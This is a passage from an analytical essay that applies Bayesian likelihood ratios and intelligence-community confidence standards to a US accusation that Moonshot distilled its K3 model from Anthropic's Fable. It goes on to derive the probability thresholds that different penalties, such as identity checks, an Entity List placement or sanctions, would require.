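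The directive separates confidence from probability. Confidence describes how well supported an estimate is, including the quality of the sources and how much the analysts had to assume. To prevent confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and the likelihood of an event in the same sentence. An assessment of K3 in this style would read: "It is unlikely that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers. Our confidence in this judgment is low, because the government has withheld its main evidence." Low confidence here means that a single released document could change the estimate a great deal.

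Even intelligence agencies have lacked a shared definition of "high confidence". In a paper written in 2019 and released five years later, researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024) found that the directive had never defined the levels of confidence and that agencies used different criteria for them. They listed the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons among the documents that used such language without explaining it. When Anthropic says that it attributed campaigns "with high confidence", readers have no common standard for working out what probability it means. The phrase also applies only to who ran the campaigns, not to how much Chinese models gained from them.

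ICD 203 also requires analysts to separate the information they have from the judgments they draw from it, and to consider other explanations. Both requirements would help readers of public accusations. Kratsios's sentence beginning "We have information that" meets neither. Readers cannot tell from it whether the information is an intercepted message that mentions training on Fable or an official's inference from account records.

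### Are the ratios only guesses?

Nobody has measured how often Anthropic or the White House would make a false accusation, so every ratio in the K3 example is a guess. But anyone who changes their mind after hearing an accusation has implicitly used such a ratio. Writing it down lets other people dispute it and see whether the disagreement would change the conclusion.

| Belief before the accusation | After a ratio of 2 | After a ratio of 6 |
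|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 33 percent | 60 percent |
| 40 percent | 57 percent | 80 percent |
| 60 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |

Every combination except the most skeptical gives a probability high enough for a decision that requires more than 50 percent. None reaches 95 percent, so a decision that requires that much can be made without settling which combination is best.

The objection is stronger against a single precise answer. Pessimistic but defensible figures for the first three K3 steps (0.85, 0.65 and 0.2) give a combined chance of 11 percent, while generous ones (0.99, 0.95 and 0.6) give 56 percent. Someone who quotes "30 percent" without that range claims to know more than the public evidence allows.

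### Does discounting reward careful thieves?

A laboratory that hides its traffic well leaves less evidence, so a reader who follows Bayes' rule will believe its accusers less. To that extent, discounting rewards careful thieves. But the reader need not treat missing proof as proof of innocence. Suppose a provenance test would find nothing in 90 percent of models built through theft and 99 percent of other models. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.91 and should lower a 40 percent belief in theft only to 38 percent.

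Concealment can be evidence of distillation, because false identities and accounts that appear to be in other countries are more common among distillers than among ordinary customers. This evidence is weaker in China, where ordinary programmers also have to get around Anthropic's restrictions.

If people believed every accusation that nobody can check, a developer could damage a rival's share sale with an invented charge, and would have less reason to collect good evidence or submit to an audit. The better response to careful thieves is to make evidence easier to get, through planted answers or independent inspection of logs, and to use defenses that don't depend on knowing who the thief is.

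### When a decision cannot wait

Officials often have to act before the evidence is complete, and how confident they need to be depends on the action. If acting on a false accusation does k times as much harm as ignoring a true one, acting is justified when the probability that the accusation is true exceeds k / (k + 1). The same reasoning applies to standards of proof in court. The ratios of harm below are again illustrative.

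| Action | Harm of acting on a false accusation, compared with ignoring a true one | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on suspicious accounts | One-ninth as large | 10 percent |
| A confidential demand for the accused company's explanation | One-quarter as large | 20 percent |
| Placement on the Entity List | Equal | 50 percent |
| Sanctions that cut the company off from banks and investors | Four times as large | 80 percent |

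Officials should judge each action by the probability of the claim that justifies it. At 30 percent, the Fable accusation justifies identity checks and a demand for an explanation, but not a listing. The illustrative 76 percent chance that Moonshot was behind some of the unauthorized collection would justify a listing on that ground, if officials considered such collection serious enough, but not sanctions, which have an 80 percent threshold. A penalty meant to recover what K3 supposedly gained from Fable would have to rest on the claim about share, the least probable of the claims.

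People who agree on the evidence can still disagree about what to do. An official whose threshold for a listing is a 25 percent chance of guilt would list Moonshot if the Fable accusation alone put that chance at 30 percent. Critics could accept the estimate and still object to how the official weighed the harms. Much of the harm from a mistaken listing would fall on Moonshot's employees, investors and American customers, so officials who consider only the harm to American developers will set the threshold too low.

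Governments can also act without a finding against any company, as the Commerce Department did with its new rule on overseas computing power. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on overseas data centers with advanced Nvidia chips. The rule would do just as much harm to a company that relied on those data centers equally but had no record of model theft.

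A government that must act quickly can impose a temporary penalty, which requires less confidence than a permanent one. Suppose a six-month penalty did a wrongly accused company a quarter of the harm of a permanent one but prevented as much damage if the accusation was true. The threshold for the harshest sanctions in the table would drop from 80 to 50 percent. The government would have six months to let an independent examiner see its evidence, and would have to meet the 80 percent threshold before making the penalty permanent.
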